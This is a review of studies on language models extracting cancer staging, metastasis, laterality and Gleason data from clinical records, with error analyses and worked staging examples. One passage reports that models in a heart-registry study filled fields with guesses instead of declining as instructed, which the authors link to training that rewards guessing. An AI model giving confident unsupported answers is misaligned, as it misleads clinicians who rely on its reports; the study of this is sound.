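Accuracy can be misleading when a finding is rare, as with metastases in distant lymph nodes. The registry recorded them in only 2 of the 116 Emory test patients. MedGemma flagged those 2 and 9 others.

| | Registry: yes | Registry: no |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma: yes | 2 | 9 |
| MedGemma: no | 0 | 105 |

MedGemma's output matched the registry for 107 of 116 patients, an accuracy of 92%. But 9 of its 11 positives were false against the registry, a precision of 18%. Labeling every patient negative would have been 98% accurate and missed both true cases. MedGemma's 100% recall is also weak evidence of its performance, because it is based on only those two patients.

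MedGemma's precision for distant-node metastases was low largely because only 2 of the 116 patients had them. The model wrongly flagged 9 of the other 114, or about 8%. If 46 patients had had these metastases and the model had found them all, the same 8% error rate among the remaining 70 would have produced five or six false positives, and precision would have been nearly 90%. Bone and liver metastases were more common in the test group, at 16% and 12% of patients, and MedGemma's precision for them was 0.79 and 0.80.

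Balaji and colleagues didn't sort the nine false positives by cause. Some may be real metastases missing from the registry. Others may be regional lymph nodes, which in lung cancer include those in the middle of the chest and just above the collarbone. A model that looks for "metastatic" near "lymph node" would flag these patients too.

The same problem affects the Basel figures. Only 7% of the answers in the reference standard were positive, so marking every site as free of metastasis would have scored 92.7%. The human coders scored 98.4%, and Passweg and colleagues had decided in advance to count a model as comparable if it scored no more than five points lower. A model that found no metastases would have missed that threshold by less than a point. The team describes the margin as a test of whether the models deserved further work rather than a limit for clinical safety.

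In their study of surgical pathology reports, Chow and colleagues measured an accuracy of 16.4% for distant metastasis, although their system averaged 92% across the ten cancers. A report on a removed organ usually contains nothing about the rest of the body, and the team traced the low score to inconsistent ways of recording this lack of evidence in the reports and the reference standard. The 16.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often the model missed a real metastasis.

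### New tumours, old tumours and dates

Even a confirmed tumour in a second organ may not be a metastasis, because some patients have two separate cancers. Some of the text that Balaji and colleagues classed as ambiguous mentioned a possible second primary tumour, which a model could mistake for a metastasis.

A system can also make the opposite mistake. Chow and colleagues' system first decides whether a report describes cancer surgery, then chooses a form for one organ. It wrongly accepted some reports on large metastatic deposits. The test set also included reports on two primary tumours or on cancers outside the system's ten types. Over 30 repeated runs, the system sent these to a single organ's form 55% of the time, most often the lung cancer form.

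Timing also complicates the comparison, because registry fields describe spread at diagnosis, while later notes describe the cancer at the time of writing. The 30-day limit on notes kept most later progression out of the main Emory test, but if a biopsy confirmed bone metastases three weeks after diagnosis, the notes would show them and the registry might not have been updated. Some of the nine "wrong" registry labels could have arisen this way.

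*More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) reports an interview with Aaron Cohen, head of oncology research at Flatiron Health, which turns cancer records into research data and had used a Claude-based model to find progression in 14 types of cancer. Cohen said the model's estimates of how long patients lived without progression nearly matched those from human abstractors, but that it did less well in endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. The model had trouble distinguishing tests that lead to a first diagnosis of advanced disease from early signs of progression. He said human abstractors tend to struggle with the same cases. This is the company's own account, and the article gives no error rate.

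Flatiron also checked how well a model found metastatic breast cancer and its date across patient groups. Recall was lower for patients aged 75 and over. Cohen suggested that some older patients spend the winter in another state and see a different doctor there, which leaves gaps in the record.

The Basel results also suggest that changes over time are harder to extract than the locations of metastases. When the five models reported progression, they were correct 70–78% of the time, compared with 97% for the human coders. The models had located metastases with more than 95% accuracy in mostly the same scan reports. However, each model received only one report per examination, without the earlier scans or clinic notes that might have shown whether the cancer had progressed.

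### Laterality

Researchers have tested the extraction of laterality much less often than that of metastasis. Yamagishi, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering*, used 135 Japanese reports on lung cancer scans, for which nine radiologists had each written one report on each of the same 15 patients. A Japanese version of Llama 2 7B extracted the tumour's size, side and position in the lung, and two radiologists checked the answers.

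The model got both side and position right in 112 reports (83%), while a simpler program that used word-matching rules did so in 34%. In 22 of the model's 23 failures, it omitted information that was in the report, and in the other it gave the wrong position. It left the side blank in 17 reports but never gave the wrong side. These omissions resemble the missed disease sites in the lymphoma reports.

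These blanks don't show that the model was generally cautious, because it invented a tumour size for 22 reports that gave none. The reports were a fairly easy test of laterality, because every patient had a primary tumour on one side only.

A study outside cancer found the opposite pattern. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, the study of stroke procedures, radiologists checked 100 summaries from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found 114 hallucinations, 51 of which were wrong sides. Each model gave a side for the reopened blood vessel in 54 to 64 of its summaries, and 70–79% of those sides were correct. Each model therefore gave the correct side in fewer than half of its summaries.

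The different tasks may explain the contrast. Yamagishi and colleagues' model filled in fixed fields and could leave one empty, whereas the stroke models wrote a paragraph, in which a vessel name usually comes with a side. The stroke prompt explained the score for restored blood flow in detail but didn't mention side, so it isn't surprising that the models often left it out. Wrong sides are more worrying than missing ones, because a reader of the summary has no reason to doubt them.

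### Breasts, kidneys and other paired organs

For paired organs, researchers often need to know what each side contains rather than which side has the cancer. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) therefore asked about left and right separately for the breast and prostate. They used one prompt to ask for the types of cancer in the left breast, with an instruction to ignore the right, and another to do the reverse. They could then record cancer on both sides without a special code for "both". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on labelled reports and compared it with a second human annotator, a medical student, on 294 breast, 72 kidney and 130 prostate reports.

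| Field | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer types in the left breast | 99.3% | 94.2% |
| Cancer types in the right breast | 96.6% | 95.2% |
| Side and part of the kidney | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| Lesion in the left side of the prostate | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Lesion in the right side of the prostate | 96.2% | 95.4% |

None of these scores measures laterality alone. Placing a kidney tumour in the upper part instead of the lower counts as the same error as recording the wrong kidney. The 87.5% corresponds to nine errors in 72 reports, and Liu and colleagues don't break them down. They also tested GPT-4 without extra training, but published only how often it got every field in a report right, which was 84% for breast reports, 81% for kidney reports and 93% for prostate reports.

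The comparison with the human favours the trained model, because the first annotator's answers were the reference standard and the model had learned from labels of the same kind. Those answers were sometimes wrong, so some of the model's apparent laterality errors could be the annotator's. When the team examined disagreements between its two annotators, it found that mix-ups of left and right were common in the kidney reports.

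At least 22 of the 294 breast reports must have covered both breasts, because 166 included the right breast and 150 the left. A model has the most opportunity to attach a finding to the wrong side in these reports, but they have no separate score.

*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* (2026) describes another way to keep the sides separate, using a rule-based program that splits each pathology report into left-breast and right-breast sections before extracting anything. This should prevent many substitutions if the headings are clear, but there is no figure for how often the program assigns the correct side.

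*Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (Mallick and Roy, 2026) is the largest direct test of laterality, using 1,113 mouth cancer reports from a hospital in Kolkata. It mainly tested two "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Tev1 4B got the side of the tumour right in 95.7% of reports and Nimble 9B in 94.6%. GLM-5.3-flash, which writes its answers, did about as well on side, although its 98.6% average across all fields was far higher than theirs. The similar scores on side from quite different models may mean that some of the remaining errors are in the reports or the reference standard. A pathologist was still reviewing the disagreements when the study appeared.

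These reports often mention two sides, because the surgeon may remove a tumour from one side of the mouth and lymph nodes from either or both sides of the neck. Mallick and Roy told the models to take the tumour's side from the tumour specimen and each node's side from the label on the neck specimen. Tev1's answers were still contradictory for 42 reports, for example giving a result for nodes on a side where it had recorded no neck surgery. A model can evidently identify the tumour's side correctly and still confuse the sides of the nodes. GLM-5.3-flash's answers had no such contradictions, and the reference standard had them in three reports.

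GPT-5, a newer general-purpose model, did well on a related task in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2026). It recorded which limbs were affected by lymphedema, a swelling caused by poor lymph drainage, using a separate yes-or-no field for each arm and leg. The researchers checked 25 patients against their original notes and found one error for the left leg, one for the right leg and none for either arm. Even a perfect result in 25 patients is compatible with a true error rate of about 11%. At an earlier step, GPT-5 had condensed each patient's notes into a summary, and one of the 50 summaries the researchers checked left out an affected leg, an omission that separate fields for each side can't prevent.

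### How little is known about side

Only five of these studies provide scores that involve side, and two of them are not about cancer.

| Study | Models | Material tested | Is side scored on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | Japanese Llama 2 7B | 135 lung scan reports | Yes, from the error counts |
| Liu and colleagues | Trained Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 | 496 breast, kidney and prostate reports | No |
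| Mallick and Roy | Tev1 4B, Nimble 9B, Qwen3.5 9B, GLM-5.3-flash | 1,113 mouth cancer reports | Yes |
| *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 100 stroke procedure reports | Yes, but not for cancer |
| Fisher and colleagues | GPT-5 | 25 lymphedema patients | By limb, but not for cancer |

The only separate laterality scores for cancer come from lung scans of 15 patients and one hospital's mouth cancer reports. The breast and kidney, where the wrong side could mean the wrong organ, have only combined scores. None of the five studies reports a separate error rate for patients with cancer on both sides, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. Research on radiologists' own laterality errors is also sparse, according to *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, although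 several teams have begun to use language models to detect them.

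## Studies that sort the errors by type and cause

Accuracy and F1 don't show which kinds of error a model made. Someone has to read and classify each error, and few research teams have done so. The three most useful studies cover head and neck cancer, kidney cancer and heart procedures.

### How often each type of error occurs

*Validating large language model–assisted data extraction from clinical notes* (van Koevorden, Aben and colleagues, 2026) compared an open-source language model with two physicians at extracting 29 categories of information from the records of 60 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,482 pages in all. Six clinical experts judged 2,555 values. In a blinded first step, they marked whether the model's value matched the human consensus. They then sorted the mismatches into five types: incorrect, incomplete, missing, hallucination and overcomplete, which presumably means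 that the answer contained more than it should.

Hallucinations made up 0.16% of the values, which works out to four. The model's accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology to 90% for patient characteristics, so it must have made between 250 and 660 errors, of which less than 2% were hallucinations.

The experts also rated 68 values (2.7%) as high-impact errors. They rated the hallucinations as low-impact, so the high-impact errors were mostly values that were wrong, incomplete, missing or padded with unnecessary information. Their ratings varied widely, though, and another panel might have counted far more or fewer high-impact errors.

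*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) studied two heart registries of the American College of Cardiology. As in cancer registries, trained abstractors answer a long list of defined questions from each patient's record. After a pilot on three patients in a registry of implanted heart devices, the team tested 232 questions on 25 patients in CathPCI, which covers cardiac catheterization and procedures that open blocked arteries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the easier ones. Of 4,214 responses, 87% matched the abstractors' consensus exactly, 2% matched it partly, 9% were wrong, and 1% were refusals to answer.

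Wrong answers therefore outnumbered missing ones by about nine to one. Some of the cancer studies found the same imbalance, and others found the reverse:

| Study and model | Wrong or unsupported values | Missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Matheson and colleagues, two Claude models | about 380 | 43 |
| Faiz and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | about 75 | about 29 |
| Passweg and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 14 |
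| Passweg and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 49 |
| Yamagishi and colleagues, Japanese Llama 2 7B, side and position only | 1 | 22 |

The two models in the Basel study by Passweg and colleagues read the same 300 scan reports but erred in opposite directions, so the balance of error types must depend partly on the model. The middle column combines hallucinations and substitutions because most of these studies didn't separate them.

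Hallucination still gets most of the attention. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, a study of breast pathology reports, describes it as a critical consideration for clinical use but did not count it directly, looking for indirect evidence in precision and recall. GPT-4o mini had a precision of only 56–60% for HER2, a protein that helps determine drug treatment, and the study took this as a possible sign of false positives. But misread results also lower precision.

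These counts don't support the common claim that hallucination is the main danger in extraction, if hallucination means a value with no basis in the record. Van Koevorden and colleagues looked for such values and found four, none of them serious. The claim is more reasonable if hallucination includes every wrong value, since wrong values were the most common error for Llama 3.3 in Basel and for Claude in the heart registry. Four cases are far too few to show how much harm an invented value could do, and a count gives an invented smoking history the same weight as an invented liver metastasis.

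### How the definitions change the rates

The same mistake can have a different name in each study. In the invented breast cancer report used earlier, the cancer is in the left breast and the only metastatic site is the liver. The table shows how four studies would probably classify three wrong answers about that patient. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, one of the four, is about summaries for newborns leaving intensive care. Its error types are close to hallucination, omission and substitution as defined here.

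| Study | "Right" instead of "left" | "Liver, bone" instead of "liver" | No metastatic site given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Koevorden and colleagues | Incorrect | Overcomplete or hallucination | Missing |
| *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* | Contradiction | Unsupported assertion | Omission |
| Matheson and colleagues | Mismatch | Partial match | Declined |
| Faiz and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Omission |

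A model that made all three mistakes would have two hallucinations by the last definition and perhaps none by the first. Matheson and colleagues call an answer a partial match when it contains the reference value, and they include partial matches in their overall accuracy of 89.6%. By that rule, the invented bone metastasis would not lower the model's score.

Their recall figures also need careful interpretation, because recall as they calculate it falls only when the model gives no answer. One registry question asks why the patient came to the catheterization laboratory. The model answered it for all 25 patients and was right about three, which gave a precision of 12% and a recall of 100%. The usual method would give 12% for both.

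The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator, because a model can wrongly fill in a missing value only where the record has gaps. Suppose that 10% of the 2,555 values in the head and neck study had no answer in the record, and that all four hallucinations were among them. The rate among those missing values would be 4 in about 256, or 1.6%, ten times the published rate for all values. A hospital whose records have many gaps should therefore expect more hallucinations than one with complete records, even if both use the same model.

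### What causes the errors

The kidney cancer study looks most closely at why errors happen. *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* (Hein, 2025) describes how a team at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, extracted tumour subtypes, procedures, anatomical sites and laboratory stain results from kidney pathology reports. The team compared the model's output with answers that people had prepared, then classified every mismatch by its source (the model, the human answer or a gap in the list of fields), whether it was clinically significant, and the context in which it arose. The researchers identified 13 kinds of error and used them to revise the instructions before running the model again.

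The final F1 for tumour subtype was 0.99 across 3,520 reports. Hein warns against giving this score much weight, partly because the team revised the reference answers while developing the instructions, so the two were not independent. F1 also treats a change from "negative" to "positive" the same as a difference in wording. In the last round, 15 of the 28 remaining formatting errors occurred because the model did not change "diffusely" to "diffuse". These errors would not affect treatment, so a study that reported only the total number of errors would make the model look worse than it was.

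Many of the more interesting errors came from unclear field definitions. For example, the team had not decided whether to record a kidney removal as a "nephrectomy" or a "resection" when the report used both words, or which result to keep when a report described the same protein as both "positive" and "intact". The model applied its instructions consistently enough to expose these gaps, whereas a human abstractor facing the same questions might have settled them differently from one report to the next without anyone noticing.

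Stage is especially prone to this problem because it can be written in several ways. A project in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the annual congress of the European radiotherapy society ESTRO, extracted age, sex, smoking history and tumour type with at least 98% accuracy but stage with only 57.3%. The researchers thought this was probably because some notes gave a TNM code and others a stage group. If that is right, many of the remaining 43% may have been correct stages in the wrong format.

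Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, ran 15 models on pathology and scan reports from three countries, covering several cancers and dementia. Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters scored 0.77 on average and those with more than 150 billion scored 0.78, although the smallest models did much worse. The complexity of a field and the variation in human annotations affected scores more than model size or prompt style. A larger model would therefore probably not have fixed most of the errors that Hein's team found in its definitions.

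Instructions can also omit the conventions of medical language. A pathologist who writes "consistent with clear cell" cancer is giving a diagnosis, but the model interpreted the phrase as doubtful, as most people would in ordinary English. The Texas team corrected this by adding the convention to the prompt. The Emory abstractors followed a similar convention for liver lesions.

Even when a question is clearly defined, the record may contain several answers. In the pilot of the heart registry study, the model searched each patient's record for every source that might answer a question. Questions about medical history and risk factors had an average of 89 possible sources, and the model could get an answer from only 42% of them. Some of those sources will repeat one another, since doctors often copy text from old notes into new ones, and some will conflict. If a provisional cancer stage appears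 in ten notes and the corrected stage in one, a model may well choose the provisional stage. That error would be a substitution, and a reviewer would find ten notes that seem to confirm the wrong stage.

In their main test, Matheson and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by giving the model only the document types that abstractors had selected for each group of questions. Their 9% error rate may therefore be lower than the same models would have on whole records.

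Reports on several tumours or specimens cause a related problem, because a model can attach a real result to the wrong tumour or specimen. The hardest reports for the Texas team came from outside hospitals that had sent tissue for a second opinion. The outside hospital's "Specimen B" might be "Specimen A" in the Texas report, with nothing to connect the two names, and some stain results had no specimen name.

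The synthetic biopsy report in *CONTEXT-PCa* shows how this could affect grade and side together. It describes Gleason 3+4 cancer at the left tip of the prostate, Gleason 3+3 cancer at the left base and benign samples from the right. Tumour size raises the same difficulty in breast cancer, where *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* found that most reports gave more than one size.

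Dates were the hardest fields in the heart registry. Mean accuracy was 96.1% on 62 questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, 76.6% on 22 questions that needed clinical interpretation and 62.0% on questions about when something happened. The last figure comes from only four questions:

| Timing question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arrival at hospital | 20% |
| Discharge from hospital | 60% |
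| End of procedure | 80% |
| Start of procedure | 88% |

Without the arrival question, the average would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation. The arrival question was difficult because the ambulance handover, the triage note and the nursing record can each give a different time. The start of a procedure usually has a more obvious record.

Cancer records have similar conflicts, since the biopsy, pathology report and clinic visit may each give a different date for the same diagnosis. *CONTEXT-PCa* addresses one such conflict by linking a prostate specimen to a scan only if the specimen was taken within three months after the scan and before any treatment. Without such a rule, a model could wrongly combine last year's scan with this year's grade, even if it extracted both values correctly.

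Some errors arise because the model never receives the relevant text, as with six of MedGemma's 23 disagreements at Emory. The same thing may have happened in the heart registry. On a question about planned bypass surgery, the model gave 17 right answers and one wrong one, and declined to answer for six patients. For some bypass questions, the team gave the model only the discharge summary. If this was one of them, the answers for those six patients may have been in other documents.

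An instruction can have the same effect as missing text. The Texas team told its model to "focus on the current specimen, not past medical history", and the model then ignored the history section even when it helped to explain the current specimen. Hein calls this "malicious compliance". In a cancer record, the history might be the only section that names the original tumour, so the same instruction could easily lead a model to record a metastasis as a new primary cancer.

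Finally, models tend to fill a field even when they are allowed to leave it blank. Matheson and colleagues instructed their model to answer when confident and otherwise decline, but it declined only 43 times in 4,214. It gave an arrival time for all 25 patients and got 20 of them wrong. They suggest that training is the cause, because a model rewarded only for correct answers scores better by guessing than by declining. The same tendency might explain some of the T stages that Győrffy's model hallucinated for blank fields. In the heart registry, however, the abstractors usually agreed on an answer, so most of the wrong guesses were probably substitutions.

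### Disagreement between human extractors

In the head and neck study, the two physicians who extracted the same facts by hand disagreed on 29% of values (margin of error 25% to 33%). Whenever they disagreed, at least one of them must have differed from the final consensus, so on average each physician differed from it at least 14% of the time. The model's mismatch rate was between 10% and 26%, depending on the category. The comparison is rough because the experts may have judged matches more leniently than the team judged disagreements between physicians, but it suggests that the model was not much worse than one physician working alone.

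In the heart registry study, by contrast, the two certified abstractors agreed about 98% of the time, far above the model's accuracy. They worked for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the registry gave them a written definition for every question. The physicians in the head and neck study may have had looser definitions and less practice, which would explain much of the gap between 98% and 71%.

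Matheson and colleagues did not record agreement by category, so the abstractors could have agreed 98% of the time overall and still disagreed often on the hard questions. Two per cent of 4,214 is about 84 disagreements. Even if all of them concerned the 26 questions on interpretation and timing, which had roughly 640 answers, the abstractors would have agreed on 87% of those answers. The model's accuracy on the same questions averaged 74%. At least in this registry, the hard questions usually had an answer that trained people could find.

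In some cancer reports the ambiguity seems to be more basic. Spaanderman and colleagues measured agreement between annotators before they settled their differences, and compared it with the best model's score against the final answers:

| Reports | Agreement between annotators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-tissue tumours, English | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, Dutch | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Melanoma | 0.76 | 0.81 |
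| Sarcoma | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The soft-tissue fields included tumour location and grade. These figures make the models look somewhat better than they are relative to the annotators. Both people's mistakes lower the score when one annotator is compared with another, while the model is scored against answers that the annotators had already discussed and corrected. The team also chose the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt for each set of reports. Still, if two annotators agree only about 70% of the time, a model that scores 95% against one of them has probably learned that person's habits.

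In *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability*, 26 oncologists, resident doctors and medical students took part in an experiment on extracting information from cancer records. The experienced clinicians agreed with one another more consistently than the students did, and a prompt with worked examples improved the students' agreement. Many extraction studies use students or residents as annotators, so their reference standards may be less reliable than ones made by senior specialists.

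Data that hospital staff enter in routine work also contain errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports a radiotherapy test in which the model's specific values differed from the routine data in 8.6% of cases. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data differed from the reviewed values, so some of the model values that looked like errors may have been correct.

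People and models sometimes make errors on the same records. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a model was 92.3% accurate at identifying where a patient was to receive radiotherapy, compared with 91.3% for a medical physicist and 97.1% for a radiation oncologist. The model disagreed with the reference standard in eight cases, and in four of these, the physicist, the oncologist or both also made an error. Some notes described several lesions, only some of which needed treatment, and others recorded a plan that was still changing, such as "may benefit from RT". The physicist and the oncologist rated the eight disagreements as severe on average.

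## How a wrong value could change treatment: reasoning from the staging and treatment rules

The studies described so far scored extracted values against a reference standard, and none examined whether a wrong value affected a treatment decision. But staging manuals and treatment guidelines are precise enough to show which errors could change a patient's treatment. This reasoning assumes that the wrong value reaches whoever chooses the treatment, that nobody corrects it first, and that the choice follows the guideline. The patients in the examples are invented.

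### A wrong side can raise the stage of a lung cancer

In lung cancer, the N category depends on whether the affected lymph nodes are on the same side of the chest as the tumour. Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* that cancer in the nodes of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, is N2 on the tumour's side and N3 on the other. The ninth edition, in force since January 2025, splits N2 into N2a, for one group or "station" of nodes, and N2b, for several.

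Suppose a patient has a 2.5 cm tumour in the right lung, cancer in one lymph node station to the right of the windpipe, and no distant spread. That is T1c N2a M0, stage IIB. A model extracts the position of the nodes correctly but returns "left" for the tumour. If a program or a person then works out N from those two fields, the nodes will appear to be on the opposite side from the tumour and be classed as N3 instead of N2a. That makes the cancer stage IIIB, two groups higher than the correct stage.

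The table gives the stage groups for other tumour sizes, all with M0. They come from the Royal College of Pathologists' *UICC staging of lung carcinomas (TNM 9th edition)* and match those in the American Cancer Society's *Non-small Cell Lung Cancer Stages*.

| Tumour | True stage if N2a | True stage if N2b | Stage with the tumour's side wrong (N3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | IIB | IIIA | IIIB |
| T2 | IIIA | IIIB | IIIB |
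| T3 | IIIA | IIIB | IIIC |
| T4 | IIIB | IIIB | IIIC |

Only the T2 tumour with N2b nodes stays in the same group. The change is larger for nodes at the root of the lung, which are N1 on the tumour's side and N3 on the other. Recording the wrong side would move a T1 tumour with these nodes from stage IIA to IIIB. The effect can be even greater for a second tumour nodule, which makes the cancer T4 if it is in a different lobe of the same lung and M1a if it is in the other lung. With no affected nodes, a wrong side would move the patient from stage IIIA to IVA.

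Many side errors do not change the stage. Nodes just above the collarbone are N3 on either side, and *Clinical TNM Lung Cancer Staging* notes that nodes below the fork of the windpipe always count as being on the tumour's side. If the model reverses the side of both the tumour and the nodes, N stays the same. And if the report says "N2" and the model copies it, N does not have to be derived from the side.

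The step from stage to treatment is less certain. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) guideline for non-small cell lung cancer, *Management of Stage III NSCLC* (2023), allows surgery for N2 disease after initial drug treatment or chemoradiation, on conditions that include a team of specialists agreeing that no N3 nodes are involved. In *Consensus definition of stage III non-small-cell lung cancer technical resectability* (Dingemans, Opitz and colleagues, 2026), 36 experts voted over three rounds and classed N3 disease as unresectable. A related review of real cases, *Definition of resectable stage III non-small cell lung cancer*, put the figure for unresectability in N3 disease at 95%.

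Dingemans and colleagues wrote their definition for trial entry criteria, and the experts agreed unanimously that experienced thoracic surgeons should make the decision within a multidisciplinary team. An N3 label usually rules out surgery, but some surgeons do operate on N3 disease. *Real-world insights into multidisciplinary management and outcomes* (2026) reports that patients with N3 disease benefited from surgery when they had effective drug treatment first. The study was observational, so the surgeons may have picked the patients who had responded best.

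A patient who misses surgery this way would still have a chance of cure. For unresectable stage III disease in a fit patient, ASCO recommends chemotherapy together with 60 Gy of radiation, then up to a year of the immunotherapy drug durvalumab if the cancer hasn't progressed. It is hard to say how much worse off the patient would be. Cortinovis, Canova and colleagues (2026), in *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC*, cite the KEYNOTE-671 trial in resectable disease, where five-year survival was 64.6% with the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab before and after surgery and 53.6% with placebo. The mislabelled patient would miss that treatment but would probably get durvalumab instead, so the 11-point difference doesn't measure the harm from the error.

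A laterality error can also make the stage too low. If the tumour is in the left lung and the affected nodes are on the right, the stage is IIIB. If a model returns "right" for the tumour, the stage appears to be IIB, and the patient appears suitable for an operation that would probably leave cancer behind.

ASCO recommends taking a tissue sample from the mediastinal nodes before any treatment that aims at cure, partly because scans are unreliable for assessing these nodes. Argentieri and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 61% and specificity of 79% for CT. But a biopsy wouldn't correct the side error, because it would confirm cancer in the right-sided node without showing which lung the tumour is in. To correct it, someone has to check the scan, or at least the original scan report.

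### A metastasis missed or invented

A patient with a 6 cm lung tumour, one affected lymph node station on the tumour's side and a single liver metastasis has T3 N2a M1b disease, which is stage IVA. If the model omits the metastasis and a program fills the gap with M0, as the prostate staging program described earlier did, the result is stage IIIA, and the patient appears to qualify for surgery or for chemoradiation at a curative dose. The treatment table in Empendium, a medical reference work that still uses the eighth edition's groups, lists mainly drug treatment for stage IV, with radiation to relieve symptoms.

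The consequences are less clear with one metastasis than with many. Doctors increasingly use local treatments in advanced lung cancer too, and Argentieri and colleagues leave the definition of limited spread to trials and expert judgment. An incomplete list of sites can therefore matter even when M1 is right. For example, a patient with one metastasis in the liver and one in a bone has M1c2, stage IVB disease. If a model finds only the liver metastasis, the disease is recorded as M1b, stage IVA, and the patient may look like a candidate for local treatment of a single metastasis. An extra site makes less difference when one organ already has several metastases, because M1c1 and M1c2 are both stage IVB.

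If the model reports a liver metastasis that the patient doesn't have, the stage changes from IIIA to IVA, and surgery and curative chemoradiation are no longer options. The ASCO guideline offers more protection against this error than against an omission, which wouldn't prompt anyone to look for a lesion. The guideline advises a biopsy of any suspected metastatic site seen on CT, and the radiologist will find no lesion to biopsy, so the patient loses some time but keeps the chance of cure.

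This protection works only if the doctor treats the metastasis as suspected. A field that contains "liver" has none of a radiologist's hedging and may look like a confirmed diagnosis. A biopsy can also fail to expose the error when the cancer is real but the model has put it in the wrong category. If a model reports a mediastinal node as a distant one, as MedGemma may have done for some of the Emory patients, the stage rises to IVA. A sample from that node would contain cancer and seem to support the wrong stage.

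### Gleason 3+4 and 4+3

Reversing a Gleason score changes two digits' order and nothing else in the record. Cornford, Tilki and colleagues (2026), in *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer*, the current European guideline, sort localised prostate cancers into risk groups by Grade Group, PSA and what the doctor can feel on examination. For a tumour that is confined to the prostate on examination, the rules give:

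| PSA (ng/mL) | Gleason 3+4 (Grade Group 2) | Gleason 4+3 (Grade Group 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Favourable intermediate risk | Unfavourable intermediate risk |
| 10 to 20 | Unfavourable intermediate risk | Unfavourable intermediate risk |
| Above 20 | High risk | High risk |

The reversal moves a man into another risk group only if his PSA is below 10. If his PSA is 7 and his true score is 3+4, the guideline advises against further staging scans, and he may be able to choose active surveillance, which means regular tests instead of immediate treatment. To qualify, he needs a small amount of cancer in the biopsy, for example with pattern 4 making up less than 10% of it.

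If the model returns 4+3, the guideline excludes him from surveillance. It also suggests a PSMA-PET/CT scan, which looks for prostate cancer cells around the body, or at least a bone scan and a scan of the abdomen and pelvis. He would probably then have surgery or radiotherapy, and radiotherapy is often combined with four to six months of hormone treatment. If the tumour would never have harmed him, he would have the side effects of treatment without any benefit.

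If his true score is 4+3 and the model returns 3+4, he would not get the scans that might have shown spread. The surveillance rules provide some protection if someone checks the percentage of pattern 4, because a 4+3 tumour is mostly pattern 4 and far exceeds the 10% limit. If he enters surveillance anyway, the guideline calls for a PSA test at least every six months and a repeat biopsy every two to three years. The repeat biopsy could reveal the true grade, but he may have gone years without treatment by then.

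Other guidelines put the boundary in the same place. Under the European Society for Medical Oncology's guideline, as summarised by Medical Independent (2026), men in Grade Group 3 or above should have staging scans, while men with favourable intermediate risk usually don't need them. *Trends in Active Surveillance for Men With Intermediate-Risk Prostate Cancer* uses US definitions, under which a score of 4+3 is enough to make intermediate risk unfavourable. Mistral Small 3.2 made this mistake in the study by Jo and colleagues.

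### What people's own left-right errors have done

The most direct harm from recording the wrong side would be treatment of the wrong organ. Hospitals had this problem long before language models. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, collects reports of "sentinel events", serious safety incidents that call for an immediate investigation. Its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) counts 1,575 of them, including 127 wrong surgeries. Of these surgeries, 86 were at the wrong site, and 48 of the 86 were on the wrong side.

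No patient died from a wrong surgery, but 36% of the 127 events caused severe permanent harm and 51% severe temporary harm. Most of the wrong-side procedures were probably not cancer operations. A third were nerve blocks or pain injections, and another 13% were urological procedures such as placing a stent. Reporting is voluntary, so the counts can't be used to estimate a rate or a trend. Radiotherapy to the wrong body region is also a sentinel event, but the review has no separate count for it, and it isn't among the most frequently reported types.

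Investigators identified 1,520 contributing factors in the wrong surgeries. Failure to follow procedures accounted for 12%, a missing or incomplete "time-out" (the pause in which the team confirms the patient and the plan) for 10%, and incomplete information in the electronic record for 2%. Most wrong surgeries therefore seem to happen when the last check fails, and an error in a record would normally have to get past that check too. But the people carrying out these procedures could usually read the original record, so the investigations give little idea of what would happen if the working summary itself contained the wrong side.

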